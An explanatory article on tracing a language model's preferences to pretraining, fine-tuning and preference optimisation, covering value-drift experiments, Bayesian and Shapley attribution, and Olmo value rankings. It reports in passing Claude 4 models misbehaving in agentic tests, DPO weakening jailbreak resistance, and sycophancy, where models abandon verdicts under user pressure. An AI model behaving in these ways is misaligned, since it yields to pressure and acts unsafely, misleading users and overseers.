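# Tracing an agent's preferences to its original values or to later experience

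## What it means for a preference to come from somewhere

Preference attribution means working out how far an agent's present preferences depend on its seed values and how far they depend on its later experience. The agent can be a person, a household in an economic model or an AI system, as long as it begins with some dispositions and then learns. A preference is a disposition to choose or favour one option over another, and an observer can measure it through choices, rankings or probabilities. A value, such as privacy or candour, is more general and shapes many preferences at once. An agent's seed values are the values it has before the period of experience being studied, and its later experience is everything that changes it from then on.

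Logicians who study how beliefs change, economists who study how tastes change and machine learning researchers have all worked on versions of the problem. The problem is unusually concrete for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A developer can save copies of a model during training, go back to one and train it again on different data, which nobody can do with a person.

### A neutral answer about immigration

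An assistant asked whether the country should stop immigration might set out some considerations and take no side. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked language models questions like this at successive points in their training and sorted the answers into support, neutral and oppose. Some of the models became markedly more neutral after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Such collections are usually used to teach models to follow instructions, not to shape their views on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues think GPT-3.5 likely favoured noncommittal, refusal-style answers, which the new models learned to imitate. If so, the new models' neutrality goes back to OpenAI's decisions about GPT-3.5.

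Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, might give the same answer for a different reason. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, asks it to be even-handed on political topics and generally to avoid "unsolicited political opinions", so the stance may come from its makers. But it could also come from the enormous amount of text Claude has read, some of it written in the measured tone of an encyclopaedia, or from side effects of later training that were not fully planned. We can't tell which from the answer alone. The topic is not rare, since about 5.75% of US conversations on Anthropic's consumer app touch on politics, public policy or social issues, according to *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026).

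There is some evidence that the origin of a preference matters as well as present behaviour, because models that answer a questionnaire alike can differ in how easily someone can change their answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey answers typical of Democrats or of Republicans, and compared models that had reached a similar lean by different routes. In one set of two-stage runs, an intervention that tried to override the lean during use flipped about 2% of answers when the model had leaned Republican since the first stage, and about 10% when the model had been neutral at first and acquired the lean later.

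### How a language model gets its preferences

Training begins with pretraining, the longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. Each prediction leads to small adjustments to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The result is a base model, which can continue an essay for or against immigration, depending on how the essay starts. But it assigns some continuations a higher probability than others, and in that limited sense it already has preferences.

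Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts paired with good answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, SFT minimises the average of −log π(y|x) over the examples. The formula doesn't distinguish the parts of an answer that the developers care about from the incidental parts, so an example that teaches the model to write a tidy paragraph also teaches it any opinion in the paragraph.

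Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and measures the change against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. If the two answers differ in tone and length but agree about immigration, the pair carries very little information about which position on immigration is preferred.

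In reinforcement learning (RL) the model produces its own answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scores well. The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs, or from a reward model, a second model trained to score answers as people would. Bhatia and colleagues count RL with a reward model as a form of preference optimisation, and the boundary is loose. In the version they use, training maximises

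average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the frozen earlier model, KL measures how far the new model's answer probabilities have moved away from the earlier model's, and β sets the price of moving.

The formula for the later training therefore includes the earlier model. The effect of RL or DPO on a stance depends partly on the stance the model already had, which makes it hard to separate each stage's contribution. The reward may also reflect pretraining, even when it looks like purely later experience. Developers commonly build a reward model from a pretrained language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that value biases carry over in the process.

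After a model is released, a business that builds on it can change its answers without changing its weights by giving it standing instructions, known as a system prompt. Askell and colleagues list giving balanced perspectives on controversial topics as a default that such a business may turn off, for example for debate practice. Some assistants also store memories of earlier conversations. Other developers can train a model further if its weights are public, or use its outputs to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Liu and colleagues found that the smaller models picked up the original models' political preferences even when the distillation data contained no explicit opinion questions.

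### Two meanings of "seed values"

"Seed values" can mean the agent's starting state, which is its actual condition when the period under study begins, or the specification, which is the written statement of what its makers want it to value. In a hand-built agent the two coincide. The programmer of a delivery robot might deduct one point for each minute of delay and fifty for each dented parcel. Those numbers are both the specification and the values the robot starts with. Bugs aside, asking which of the robot's preferences were original is therefore the same as asking which were intended.

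A language model has no such moment. Its weights hold dispositions from pretraining before the specification has much effect, and the specification then enters as training material. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, the company uses the document at various stages of training, and Claude itself uses it to generate synthetic data, including documents about the constitution, relevant conversations, answers in line with its values, and rankings of possible answers. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution, spoke for himself about its uses in a talk at Yale Law School. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) thinks a constitution can serve as instructions to the model, but that its more important use is in creating and grading training data. So the values on paper usually reach the model as later experience, after it already has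 others.

The gap can show in behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic investigated why Claude 4 models had misbehaved in tests where they acted as agents with tools. They concluded that the safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat, had not covered such situations, and that the model was largely "reverting to its pretraining prior" there, falling back on dispositions it had learned before the safety training.

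Specification is starting to overlap with pretraining instead of simply following it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi points out that the published constitution and discussion of it will spread through the training data of future models, including those of other companies, so those models will absorb some of the specification during pretraining. Models have also influenced the specification. Askell and colleagues credit earlier Claude models with first-draft text for parts of the constitution, so those models' trained dispositions helped shape some of what Anthropic wrote down as its intentions.

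The distinction is still useful. Comparing a model with its starting state shows what training changed, while comparing it with the specification shows whether the makers got what they asked for. Amanda Askell, the constitution's primary author, told Lawfare that without a published document people cannot always tell whether a bad or unexpected behaviour was intended or was a mistake in training. That seems right when the behaviour doesn't match the document. A match is weaker evidence of intent than it looks, because a model fine-tuned on WildChat could satisfy much of a clause about political neutrality that its developer never wrote.

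### Three readings of "comes from"

Even when the sources are clearly separated, people mean different things when they say that a preference comes from one of them. Some mean that the preference would have been different without that source (counterfactual dependence). Others mean that the source accounts for a numerical share of the preference, as in "70% of this preference is due to fine-tuning". Still others mean that a recorded chain of decisions and reasons leads from the present preference back to someone's grounds for it.

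An invented example shows how badly these can disagree. A developer has two bodies of pretraining text, one neutral in tone and one partisan, and two matching sets of fine-tuning answers. The developer trains one model on each of the four combinations. The table gives the probability that each model answers the immigration question neutrally in two imaginary worlds.

| Pretraining text | Fine-tuning answers | World A: either source is enough | World B: both are needed |
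|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | Partisan | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neutral | Partisan | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Partisan | Neutral | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Neutral | Neutral | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The developer releases the model in the bottom row. In world A, swapping the neutral fine-tuning answers for partisan ones lowers the figure only from 0.9 to 0.8, so the model would still usually be neutral. Swapping the pretraining text has the same small effect. The stance therefore doesn't depend on either source when each is considered separately, although it plainly came from somewhere. Philosophers call this overdetermination, a standard problem for counterfactual accounts of causes.

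Giving each source a share of the credit avoids this problem. The two neutral sources together raise the probability by 0.8. One common rule credits each source with the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. For fine-tuning, that is the average of 0.7 and 0.1, or 0.4. Pretraining also gets 0.4, so each source gets half the credit.

Now suppose the developer's notes show that a staff member chose the neutral answers because the specification called for even-handedness, and that nobody had immigration in mind when collecting the pretraining text. The recorded reasons lead only to the specification. So the neutral stance comes from neither source, from both equally, or entirely from the specification by way of fine-tuning, and none of these three answers is mistaken.

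In World B, changing either source drops the probability to 0.1, so the stance depends on both, and the whole rise of 0.8 can be attributed to each. Yet the averaging rule again gives 0.4 to each. "Half from pretraining" can therefore describe either a stance with a spare source or one that needs both. Anyone who wants to remove the stance needs to know which it is, and can't learn that from the percentage.

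Real training has some of this entanglement. When Bhatia and colleagues applied DPO with answers that supported immigration labelled as better, a model that already leaned that way moved much further in that direction. When they reversed the labels, it moved only partway towards opposition. How much the DPO data contributed to the model's final stance depends on the stance it already had.

### What an investigator has to fix first

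People who seem to disagree about where a preference came from often disagree about how the question is set up, so it helps to state the preference, the starting point, the alternative history and the access to the agent before collecting evidence.

The preference has to be described carefully. "Neutral on immigration" covers both an assistant that declines to discuss the subject and one that gives the best case for each side. A classifier with three categories puts them in the same one, but the first habit resembles GPT-3.5's and the second is closer to what Anthropic asks for, so they could easily have separate origins. It also matters whether the claim concerns one question or a whole topic. Bhatia and colleagues average across fifty questions on each topic and five answers to each question, which reduces chance effects of wording but may hide a strong stance on a single point.

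What counts as seed depends on the starting point. In their first experiments, Bhatia and colleagues start with the base model and deliberately leave pretraining out of the study, so the WildChat conversations count as later experience. They then study how preference optimisation changes models already trained on those conversations, which makes the same conversations part of the starting state. If the starting point is the random weights before pretraining, nearly everything is experience. Starting at the day of release makes all of training seed and leaves only instructions, memories and updates as experience. A claim that a preference is "mostly seed" is therefore meaningless without a starting point, and the sensible choice depends on who is asking. A developer deciding which dataset to repair will want to start from the base model, while a hospital worried about how a licensed assistant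 has changed since it arrived will want to start from the day of its arrival.

A claim about what a model would prefer "without that source" must also specify what happens instead. Deleting SFT is rarely a useful alternative, because the remaining text predictor may not answer the question at all. Liu and colleagues put SFT first in every training path for roughly this reason, since the models had to learn to reply with an option number before anyone could test their opinions. A workable alternative is to replace the data, either with a corpus that contains opinions in equal proportion or with another popular dataset such as Alpaca, a synthetic collection that made models in the *Value Drifts* experiments more supportive of immigration. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions about the effect of the same WildChat conversations. A single training run provides no such comparison.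 As Liu and colleagues note, each stage starts from the model that the previous one produced, so one sequence cannot separate a stage's own effect from what it inherited.

Which of these questions an investigator can answer depends on their access. An investigator with the data, the code and enough computing power can retrain the model on different data and see what changes. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, can show when a stance appeared, but not what would have happened on other data. Training logs can help support a chain of reasons even when retraining is too expensive. An outsider who wants to know why Claude is neutral about immigration has its answers and its published constitution, but no base model to compare them with.

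## When a preference divides exactly into seed and experience

If an agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and its preference depends only on a belief, the preference splits exactly into a part from the starting state and a part from experience. Few real agents work like that, but the case shows what an exact division requires. The same mathematics appears in reinforcement learning when developers penalise a model for moving away from its base model.

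### Adding up evidence in log odds

Suppose a restaurant owner can buy fish from supplier A or supplier B and wants whichever is more reliable. We can measure her preference by the probability she gives to A being more reliable. She starts at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Then she makes ten observations, such as a late delivery from A or a good review of B, each 0.8 times as likely if A is more reliable as if B is.

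By Bayes' rule, the probability of A given the evidence e is P(e|A) × P(A) / P(e). Writing the same thing for B and dividing one by the other removes P(e):

P(A|e) / P(B|e) = P(A) / P(B) × P(e|A) / P(e|B)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. When the observations are independent of one another given which supplier is better, the ratio for all ten is the product of the ten separate ratios, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* sets out. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

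log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of log likelihood ratios

For the owner, this is 1.386 − 2.231 = −0.845, which gives odds of about 0.43 to 1. Her probability for A has fallen to about 30%, so she now prefers B.

The division is exact because the likelihood ratios don't depend on the prior. A second owner who began with odds of 1 to 4 for A and saw the same ten observations would also move by −2.231 in log odds. In percentages, the first owner falls from 80% to 30% and the second from 20% to just under 3%. The first drop is much larger only because of the percentage scale, since the evidence had the same effect on both owners.

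An exact division still doesn't give sensible percentage shares. The owner's seed contributes +1.386, towards A, and her experience contributes −2.231, towards B, so dividing each by their sum gives the seed a share of −164% and experience 264%. It is better to report the two contributions themselves.

Language models can come close to this pattern when they learn from examples in a prompt, which leaves their weights unchanged. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example answers that fitted a particular persona, and measured how likely it became to answer the same way. Their equation adds a constant for the model's initial lean, a term for the examples and a term for direct interventions on the model's internal activity. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's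 answer probabilities on held-out data. The total still divides into initial lean and evidence, but the fit required each example to add less the more examples came before it.

### When the starting point washes out

The owner's prior adds 1.386 to the sum however much evidence arrives, but its effect on the probability shrinks. After a hundred observations with the same ratio, the evidence term is −22.3 and both owners give A less than one chance in a billion, so changing the seed would make no practical difference to the preference. Statisticians say that the prior has washed out, although the owners' log odds still differ by 2.77, as they did at the start.

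David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem in 1962 about two agents with different priors who watch the same endless stream of data. If the second agent assigns a nonzero probability to every event that the first considers possible, the first should be certain that their forecasts of the entire future will converge. Both agents should be certain of this if the condition holds in both directions or, as Miller and Sanchirico put it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (1996), "if they agree on what events are possible". The proof also relies on countable additivity, a rule for adding up infinitely many probabilities, and some philosophers reject that rule.

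Convergence can be slow. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture on the theorem, simulates two agents watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. A sceptic first expects heads 11% of the time and an optimist 89%. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip are about one percentage point apart, but their largest disagreement about the probability of any event in the whole future sequence of flips has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23.

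Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover a coin with one fixed bias, and QuantEcon uses a different result for that case. A second simulation, which does fit the theorem, drew each coin's bias from the sceptic's prior. The average distance after 2,000 flips was still 0.30. Convergence was slowest for coins that almost never landed heads, which the optimist had thought extremely unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists the possibility that convergence takes too long among the standard worries about such theorems.

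No amount of evidence can raise a prior of zero, since zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. If one agent is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another is certain that the figure is 75%, neither will change its estimate however many flips they watch.

The theorem is also about beliefs, and a preference usually depends on tastes as well. No observation of suppliers bears on whether the restaurant owner should want reliable fish. An owner who cares about reliability and one who cares only about price could agree on every fact about A and B and still choose differently forever. Evidence removes the influence of the seed's initial guesses about the world, but it may leave the tastes unchanged.

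### Reinforcement learning close to the base model

In RL, rewards take the place of evidence. The RL formula given earlier used β as the price of moving away from the earlier model, but some papers use 1/β. With that convention, which *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* follows, training maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the base model and a larger β now makes the reward count for more. To find the best possible π for a given prompt, define a new set of answer probabilities:

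π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and putting the result into the objective turns it into

(1/β) × log Z − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL term is zero only when its two sets of probabilities are identical, so the best policy is π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a short version of this proof.

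For two answers A and B, Z cancels:

log odds after training = log odds in the base model + β × (reward of A − reward of B)

Suppose the base model favours A by 4 to 1, the reward for A is 1 lower than the reward for B, and β is 2. The log-odds of A are then 1.386 − 2 = −0.614, so the probability of A falls from 80% to about 35%.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. As with a prior of zero, an answer that the base model could never give stays impossible whatever its reward. They also show that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, so the base model's odds do not affect the result unless several answers tie for the highest score.

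Anyone with access to both models can subtract the base model's log odds from the trained model's, but the difference is not necessarily the effect of later training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* notes that, under mild conditions, any model counts as the reward-trained version of any other for some suitably chosen reward. The subtraction therefore works even for two models with no shared history. It measures how far apart they are, but doesn't show whether the same training would have moved a different base model by the same amount.

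Real training only approximates π*. The formula describes the best policy when the probability of every answer can vary freely, but a language model produces all its answers from one set of weights. Korbak and colleagues point out that there may be no setting of those weights that matches the target, and changing the answer to one question tends to change the answers to others. The model also learns only from answers it produces. If the base model would give a particular answer once in a billion attempts, training will almost certainly never try it, however well it would score.

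Developers also stop training before it converges. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which draws on experiments by Gao and colleagues, explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from its base. If a run stops early, there may be no single β for which the formula holds.

### Forgetting in the weights

The prior in a Bayesian sum stays there permanently, but a starting state stored in weights can fade. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. AdamW, a common method for updating the weights of language models, has this built in. Rearranged slightly, the update in *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) is

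new weights = (1 − ηλ) × old weights − η × u

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the decay and u is the adjustment that the latest data call for.

The effect is easiest to follow in a linear learner, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. If ηλ is 0.01, each step multiplies the existing weights by 0.99 and then adds an update. After t steps, the weights equal 0.99^t times the starting weights plus the sum of all the updates, with older updates shrunk more. The direct contribution of the starting weights falls to 37% of its original size after 100 steps and 0.7% after 500.

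That is only the direct contribution, because the starting weights also affect the updates. A learner that starts too high makes bigger errors and gets bigger corrections. Suppose it has a single weight, and each step pulls that weight 2% of the way towards a target in addition to the 1% decay. Each step then keeps 97% of the starting weight's remaining influence, so only about 5% is left after 100 steps. The division is still exact, because the final weight equals 0.97^100 times the starting weight, plus a term that depends only on the target and the number of steps.

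In language models, the influence of old weights fades far more slowly per step. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, showed that AdamW's weights are a moving average of past updates, in which old updates fade exponentially over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the usual value of λ for large language models. With a learning rate of 0.0003, the timescale would be about 33,000 steps. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 would remove only about 0.1% of the base model's weights through decay, so most of the change would have to come from the updates. These figures assume a constant learning rate. In practice developers vary it, and as *Straight to Zero* explains, each update's contribution to the final weights then depends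 on the whole schedule.

If the later data repeat a preference that the model started with, the preference may be as strong as ever at the end, even though hardly anything of the original weights remains. The later data would then have replaced the original weights as its source.

### A sum over training examples

Deep networks aren't linear, but an exact sum exists for them too, at least in an idealised form of training. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) studied models trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the total error on the training examples fastest. He assumed infinitely small steps.

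The derivation takes three steps. A tiny change in the weights changes the model's output on a question x by the gradient of that output, which records how strongly it responds to each weight, multiplied by the change. The change in the weights is itself a sum, with one term for each training example. The change in the output is therefore a sum over training examples as well, and adding up all the changes from the beginning of training to the end gives

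final output on x = starting output on x + Σ aᵢ × K(x, xᵢ)

The path kernel K measures how similarly the outputs on x and on the training example xᵢ respond to changes in the weights, added up along the path the weights took during training. The factor aᵢ is an average of how strongly the error on xᵢ pushed the model's output on that example.

The output could be the log odds of a neutral answer about immigration over a partisan one. A training example with a noncommittal answer about taxes would then get a large term if the weight changes that favour that answer also favour neutrality on immigration, even if the two questions share no words. Domingos proved the result for training that uses all the examples at every step and sketched an extension to random batches. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends it to several training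 methods closer to those used in practice, including Adam, on which AdamW is based. This version gives the output averaged over the random choice of batches, with an error that shrinks as the learning rate does.

The first term seems to hold the seed and the second experience, as an investigator would want, but assigning effects to the two terms involves a choice. When training includes a penalty on the weights, Domingos adds its effect to the term that holds the starting output. The penalty acts throughout training, so one could just as well count it as experience.

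A more serious objection is that aᵢ and K both depend on the starting state. If two models learn to output 1 on some question, one starting at 0.9 and the other at 0, the formula attributes 0.1 to the training data in the first case and 1 in the second, although the same data would have brought either model to 1. The data's contribution looks small in the first case only because that model started close to 1.

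K has the same problem, because it accumulates along a path that begins at the starting weights. In the theory of infinitely wide networks, K hardly changes during training, so it stays close to the value set by the starting weights. Guo and colleagues explain that in networks of ordinary size, K changes during training and comes to depend on the data.

So the sum correctly describes what each example did in one particular run. It doesn't show what the examples would have done to another model, or what this model would have become without one of them, which is what influence functions try to estimate. A division holds beyond a single run only if experience makes the same contribution whatever the starting state. A Bayesian likelihood ratio meets this condition because it is the same for every prior.

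### Preferences that need both

That condition often fails. For example, an assistant's preference for answering French questions in French depends on pretraining text that included French. Suppose it also depends on later training that rewarded replying in the user's language. The figures in the table are invented.

| French in pretraining | Reward for matching the language | French questions answered in French |
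|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0% |
| Yes | No | 10% |
| No | Yes | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 90% |

Removing the French text lowers the preference by 90 percentage points, and removing the later training lowers it by 80. These reductions add up to 170 points, but the preference is only 90 points strong.

The French text alone adds 10 points, and the later training alone adds nothing. The remaining 80 points come from the interaction between them and appear only when both are present. No further experiment could show which source those points belong to, so assigning them requires a rule.

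The best-known rule is the Shapley value, the averaging rule that split the credit for the neutral stance on immigration equally between pretraining and fine-tuning. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members, and machine learning researchers now use it for attribution. Each source's share is the effect of adding it, averaged over every order in which the sources could be added. With two sources, each gets its separate effect plus half the interaction, so the French text gets 10 + 40 = 50 points and the later training gets 0 + 40 = 40.

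Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Two sources that always add the same amount get equal shares. A source that never adds anything gets nothing. If the quantity to be divided is the sum of two others, each source's share is the sum of its shares in those two. These conditions are reasonable for splitting a bill, but applying them to a trained model also requires several decisions that they don't settle.

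Dividing a preference between seed and experience requires deciding whether random weights or a different base model should stand in for a missing seed, and the shares depend on that choice. They can also change depending on whether the preference is measured in percentages or log odds.

The rule also gives equal weight to every order, although pretraining always comes before the later stages. Using only the real order would credit the French text with 10 points and the later training with 80. Domingos's formula follows the real order, as does subtracting a base model's log odds from those of the trained model. Both assign the entire interaction to experience. This is defensible if the question is what a particular stage changed, but it will make the seed look minor in any preference that pretraining prepared the model to acquire but the base model did not yet show.

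The shares also depend on how finely the investigator divides the sources. Suppose a preference disappears if either the seed or the later training is missing, so each gets half the credit. If the investigator instead counts supervised fine-tuning and RL as separate sources, and both are necessary, each of the three sources gets a third. The seed's share has dropped from a half to a third without any change in the model. An investigator who has all four figures in a table like the one above should therefore publish them, whatever rule they use to summarise them.

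Sometimes the seed also determines what the agent experiences. A restaurant owner who stops liking supplier A stops ordering from it, so she no longer gets evidence that might change her mind. In RL, two base models in the same training programme will likewise produce different answers and be rewarded for different things. If an investigator swaps the base model but keeps the programme fixed, the measured effect of the seed includes its effect on which answers the model tried. Keeping the recorded answers and their rewards fixed instead removes that effect from the comparison, so the seed may look less important than it was.

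## Measuring a preference at each stage of training

An investigator with a model's saved checkpoints can find out when a preference changed before trying to find out why. The usual procedure is to ask every checkpoint the same questions, score the answers the same way, and check whether the scores differ by more than chance. This requires no retraining, so it is a natural first step.

### Turning answers into scores

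Bhatia and colleagues took their questions from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts about values from people in 75 countries. They removed purely factual prompts, such as one asking for the current immigration rate, and kept 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics. Each checkpoint answered every question five times, with some randomness in word choice. GPT-4o then assigned each answer probabilities for the stances support, neutral and oppose.

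Averaging these probabilities over a topic gives the model's stance distribution. If p(s | x, y, T) is the probability that answer y to question x takes stance s on topic T, then

v(s, T) = average of p(s | x, y, T) over all questions x on the topic and all answers y

The drift magnitude of a stance is its change between two checkpoints, here the start and end of a training stage:

M(s, T) = v(s, T) at the end − v(s, T) at the start

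The three probabilities always add up to 1, so the three magnitudes add up to zero, and any rise in neutrality means an equal fall in support and opposition combined. Drift time measures speed as the fraction of the stage's steps that pass before the stance comes within the 95% confidence interval of its most extreme value in that stage.

The investigator still has to compare the drift with the noise. Suppose the probability of a neutral answer rises by an average of 0.12 over 50 questions, with a standard deviation of 0.30 across questions. The standard error is 0.30/√50, or about 0.04, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.04 to 0.20. The divisor is √50 rather than √250, even though each question was answered five times, because answers to the same question largely repeat each other.

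That interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. If the developer trained the model again with the examples in a different random order, the drift might be 0.02, and only repeated training runs can show how likely that is. Such runs are expensive, but Liu and colleagues repeated all five of their training paths with two additional random seeds.

### A large drift early in fine-tuning

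Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models, two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3, on either WildChat or Alpaca. Fine-tuning on WildChat made Llama 3 3B, the smallest model, much more neutral on immigration, with a drift magnitude of 0.38 and a drift time of 0.09. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised its neutrality by only 0.01 and its support by 0.15.

The models moved towards the stance that was most common in their training data. Bhatia and colleagues classified the training examples related to their topics and found that 72.3% of those from WildChat were neutral and 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive.

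The drift may have been even faster than the drift time of 9% suggests. Bhatia and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, and the dataset and batch sizes imply that the WildChat run lasted about 6,000 steps, so 9% is about the shortest drift time they could have detected.

They then continued training with preference optimisation on two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared DPO, PPO (RL with a reward model and a KL penalty) and SimPO (a variant of DPO without the frozen reference model). They conclude that this stage caused "minimal to no value drift", which is a little strong for some of their figures. On climate change, SimPO with UltraFeedback raised support by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20, both larger than Alpaca's effect on support for immigration. DPO's largest drift in the same comparison was 0.13.

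### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues think preference optimisation usually changes stances so little because the better and worse answers in the datasets tend to take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. They call the difference in stance between the two answers the value gap.

A larger Qwen model wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. The supporting answers were labelled as better in one version of the dataset, and the opposing answers were labelled as better in the other.

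When the answers supporting immigration were labelled as better, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support for it by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15. PPO changed support by 0.00 with one set of labels and by −0.02 with the other. Bhatia and colleagues attribute these small changes to PPO's KL penalty, and PPO produced larger drifts when they reduced the penalty's weight, β. SimPO's objective weakens once the better answer leads by a set margin, which may explain its modest effect.

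A wide value gap therefore makes a large drift possible, but the method and its settings determine how much values actually drift. Preference optimisation hardly changes values with some common datasets and settings, but DPO on data with a wide gap is a clear exception.

The experiments leave out pretraining, so they show how far fine-tuning moved each base model from its initial stance, but not why the model had that stance.

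### Ranking values against one another

The labels "support", "neutral" and "oppose" work well for political topics, but not for general values such as playfulness or sensitivity about mental health. Another approach is to look at which value a model favors when two conflict. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) does this for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers released its training data and a checkpoint from every stage.

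*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a longer write-up of the study, describes the test, which has 43,960 queries that each involve an implicit choice between two of 265 values. A judge model, guided by a set of example answers, rates how far the answer to each query favours each of the two values, from 0 to 6. The value with the higher rating counts as the preferred one.

A Bradley-Terry model then turns these wins and losses into a score b for each value. The same model lies behind Elo ratings, as Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026) mention in *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*. The probability that value i beats value j is

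P(i beats j) = exp(bᵢ) / (exp(bᵢ) + exp(bⱼ))

and fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed results most likely. A value that leads another by 1 should win about 73% of the time. Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same number to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A value can therefore climb the ranking simply because other values have fallen.

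Sun and colleagues applied the test to the base model and again after each of four training stages: SFT on reasoning, SFT on following instructions, DPO, and RL. The ranking changed most during instruction SFT and DPO, less during reasoning SFT, and least during RL. They suggest that RL had little effect because it rewarded only tasks whose answers could be checked automatically.

Values related to safety rose during SFT, which included explicit safety data, and fell again during DPO. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence for the fall. It found that models trained on Dolci, the preference data behind Olmo 3, were worse than the SFT model at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

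### How refusals can look like values

Much of the change in Olmo's values was a change in how often it refused requests. For some values, the example answers that favour the value most strongly are consistently refusals. A model can score highly on respect for intellectual property, for example, by declining to help. If training makes it refuse less often, its scores for intellectual property and many other values fall, even if nothing in the training data concerned intellectual property.

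The problem goes beyond Olmo. Sun and colleagues calculated how often each value's top-rated example answers were refusals, and compared this with how 12 leading models ranked the values. Claude models tended to rank the refusal-heavy values high, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 tended to rank them low. Apparent differences between models in 265 separate preferences may largely reflect how readily each model refuses.

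Refusals also complicate one of the study's most interesting results, that the researchers could predict how DPO would change Olmo's values without running it. For each pair of answers, they subtracted the model's internal activity on the worse answer from its activity on the better one. They also found a direction in that activity for each value, using example answers that expressed it. The dot product of the difference and the direction measures how strongly a pair points towards a value, and averaging over the dataset gives a prediction. The predicted and actual changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.741, where 1 would mean that both put the values in the same order. Using only 1% of the data gave similar predictions.

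Sun and colleagues found that most of the change during DPO came from fewer refusals, so a method could have predicted much of it just by detecting that the dataset discouraged refusing. They therefore built a second test using queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not refuse and example answers without refusals. Changes in value scores were still correlated with the old refusal measure, though less strongly, perhaps because cautious values tend to rise and fall together even when the model answers.

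The method based on internal activity did show some signs of picking up more than the plain meaning of the data. When they fine-tuned Olmo on buggy code, some of its safety-related values fell. The method predicted this moderately well, but one based only on the meaning of the text did not. Overall, they call their results on predicting value changes "somewhat inconclusive".

### Sycophancy before and after post-training

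Sycophancy is the tendency to give way to a user who offers no new evidence. People often blame it on post-training because post-training rewards agreement. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. The checkpoints came from 30 lineages of open models, where a lineage is the series of checkpoints leading to one released model.

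In one of their scenarios, a user describes putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. Huang and Cai write the assistant's first verdict themselves, so that every checkpoint has the same position to defend, and run each scenario once with each verdict. The user then disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. Capitulation is

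P(model abandons the first verdict after disagreement) − P(model abandons it after the neutral remark)

The subtraction matters because a model can abandon the planted verdict for reasons other than giving in to the user. At the end of the first stage of pretraining, Olmo 3 7B did so 46% of the time after a neutral remark.

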